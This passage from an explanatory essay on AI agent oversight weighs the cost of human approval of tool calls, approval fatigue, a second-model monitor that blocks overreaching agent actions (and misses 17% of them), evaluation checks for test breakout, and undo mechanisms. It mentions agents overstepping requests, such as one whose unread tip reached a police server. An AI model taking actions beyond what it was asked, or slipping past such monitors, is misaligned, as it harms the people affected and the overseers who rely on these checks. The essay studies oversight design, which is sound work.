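Approval costs time and attention. Let $r$ be the cost of reviewing one call, $b$ the probability that the call is bad, $d$ the probability that the reviewer notices if it is, and $H$ the harm that a bad call would do. Reviewing is worth its cost if

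$$r < b\,d\,H$$

Suppose a review takes 20 seconds of a person's time at $36 an hour, and so costs $0.20. If one call in a thousand is bad and the reviewer catches half of the bad ones, reviewing pays off only when a bad call would do more than $400 of damage. By this estimate, a harness should ask for approval before making a large payment but not before creating a temporary file. But the calculation treats $d$, the share of bad calls the reviewer catches, as fixed, and people are likely to be less attentive when requests are frequent and nearly always harmless.

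### Do people read what they approve?

Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of permission requests. That number alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfectly careful reviewer would also approve 93% of requests if 93% of them were fine. Measuring care would require mixing in harmful requests and counting how often users refuse them, much as Yang and colleagues planted errors in tool results.

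Older research on phone apps measured attention more directly. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, studied how people responded to the list of permissions that Android phones then showed users before they installed an app. In a laboratory study with 25 users, only 17% paid attention to the list during an installation. In an online survey of 308 people, 3% could answer all three questions about what the permissions meant. Approving an agent's command is a different task, and programmers may understand a command better than phone users understood those lists. But in both cases, a technical request interrupts someone who is trying to do something else.

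Claude Code's users also choose to review less as they gain experience. In Anthropic's autonomy study, new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of stretches of work compared with 5% for new users. They seem to be switching from approving each step to watching and interrupting when something looks wrong. That works for code because a programmer can reverse a bad edit a minute later, but it would not have stopped the tip, which was already on the police server by the time anyone could have interrupted.

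Even a careful reader can approve a mistake. The simulated customer in *τ-bench* saw the full details of the wrong lamp and confirmed the exchange. An accurate preview helps only if the person compares it with what they originally wanted.

Developers have begun to use software for part of the reviewing. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model examines risky calls before they run and blocks those that go beyond what the user asked for. In Anthropic's tests, it blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions by mistake and let through 17% of a small set of overreaching actions that agents had actually taken. It is less reliable than a person who reads every request closely, but may well be more reliable than one who has stopped reading them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a similar check for the company's evaluations. If the check detects an attempt to break out of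 a test or unexpected internet access, it stops the call, ends the task and alerts a person. The Philadelphia run needed web access for its task, so a check for unexpected access alone would not have caught it.

### Undo

If the harness can reverse an action, it can let the agent proceed and leave the checking until later. Programmers already work this way with version control, software that keeps every earlier version of a project. A mail tool can hold each message for a few minutes before sending it, and a database can mark a record as deleted and keep it for thirty days.

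Undo requires storage for old versions, and holding an email so that it can be canceled makes it arrive late. Undo also covers only the changes that the harness records. The checkpoints that Anthropic added to Claude Code in 2025, for example, could restore files that the agent had changed with its editing tools but not files changed by a shell command. Reversing several actions can also be difficult if other people have made changes in the meantime. A mistaken charge can be refunded, but the customer's rent payment may already have bounced.

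The company that runs an agent usually can't undo what the agent has done on someone else's computer. Anthropic could not withdraw the tip from the police department's records and had to ask the department to look for it. A delay before sending would have helped only if someone had read the form during it, and nobody read the form for ten weeks.
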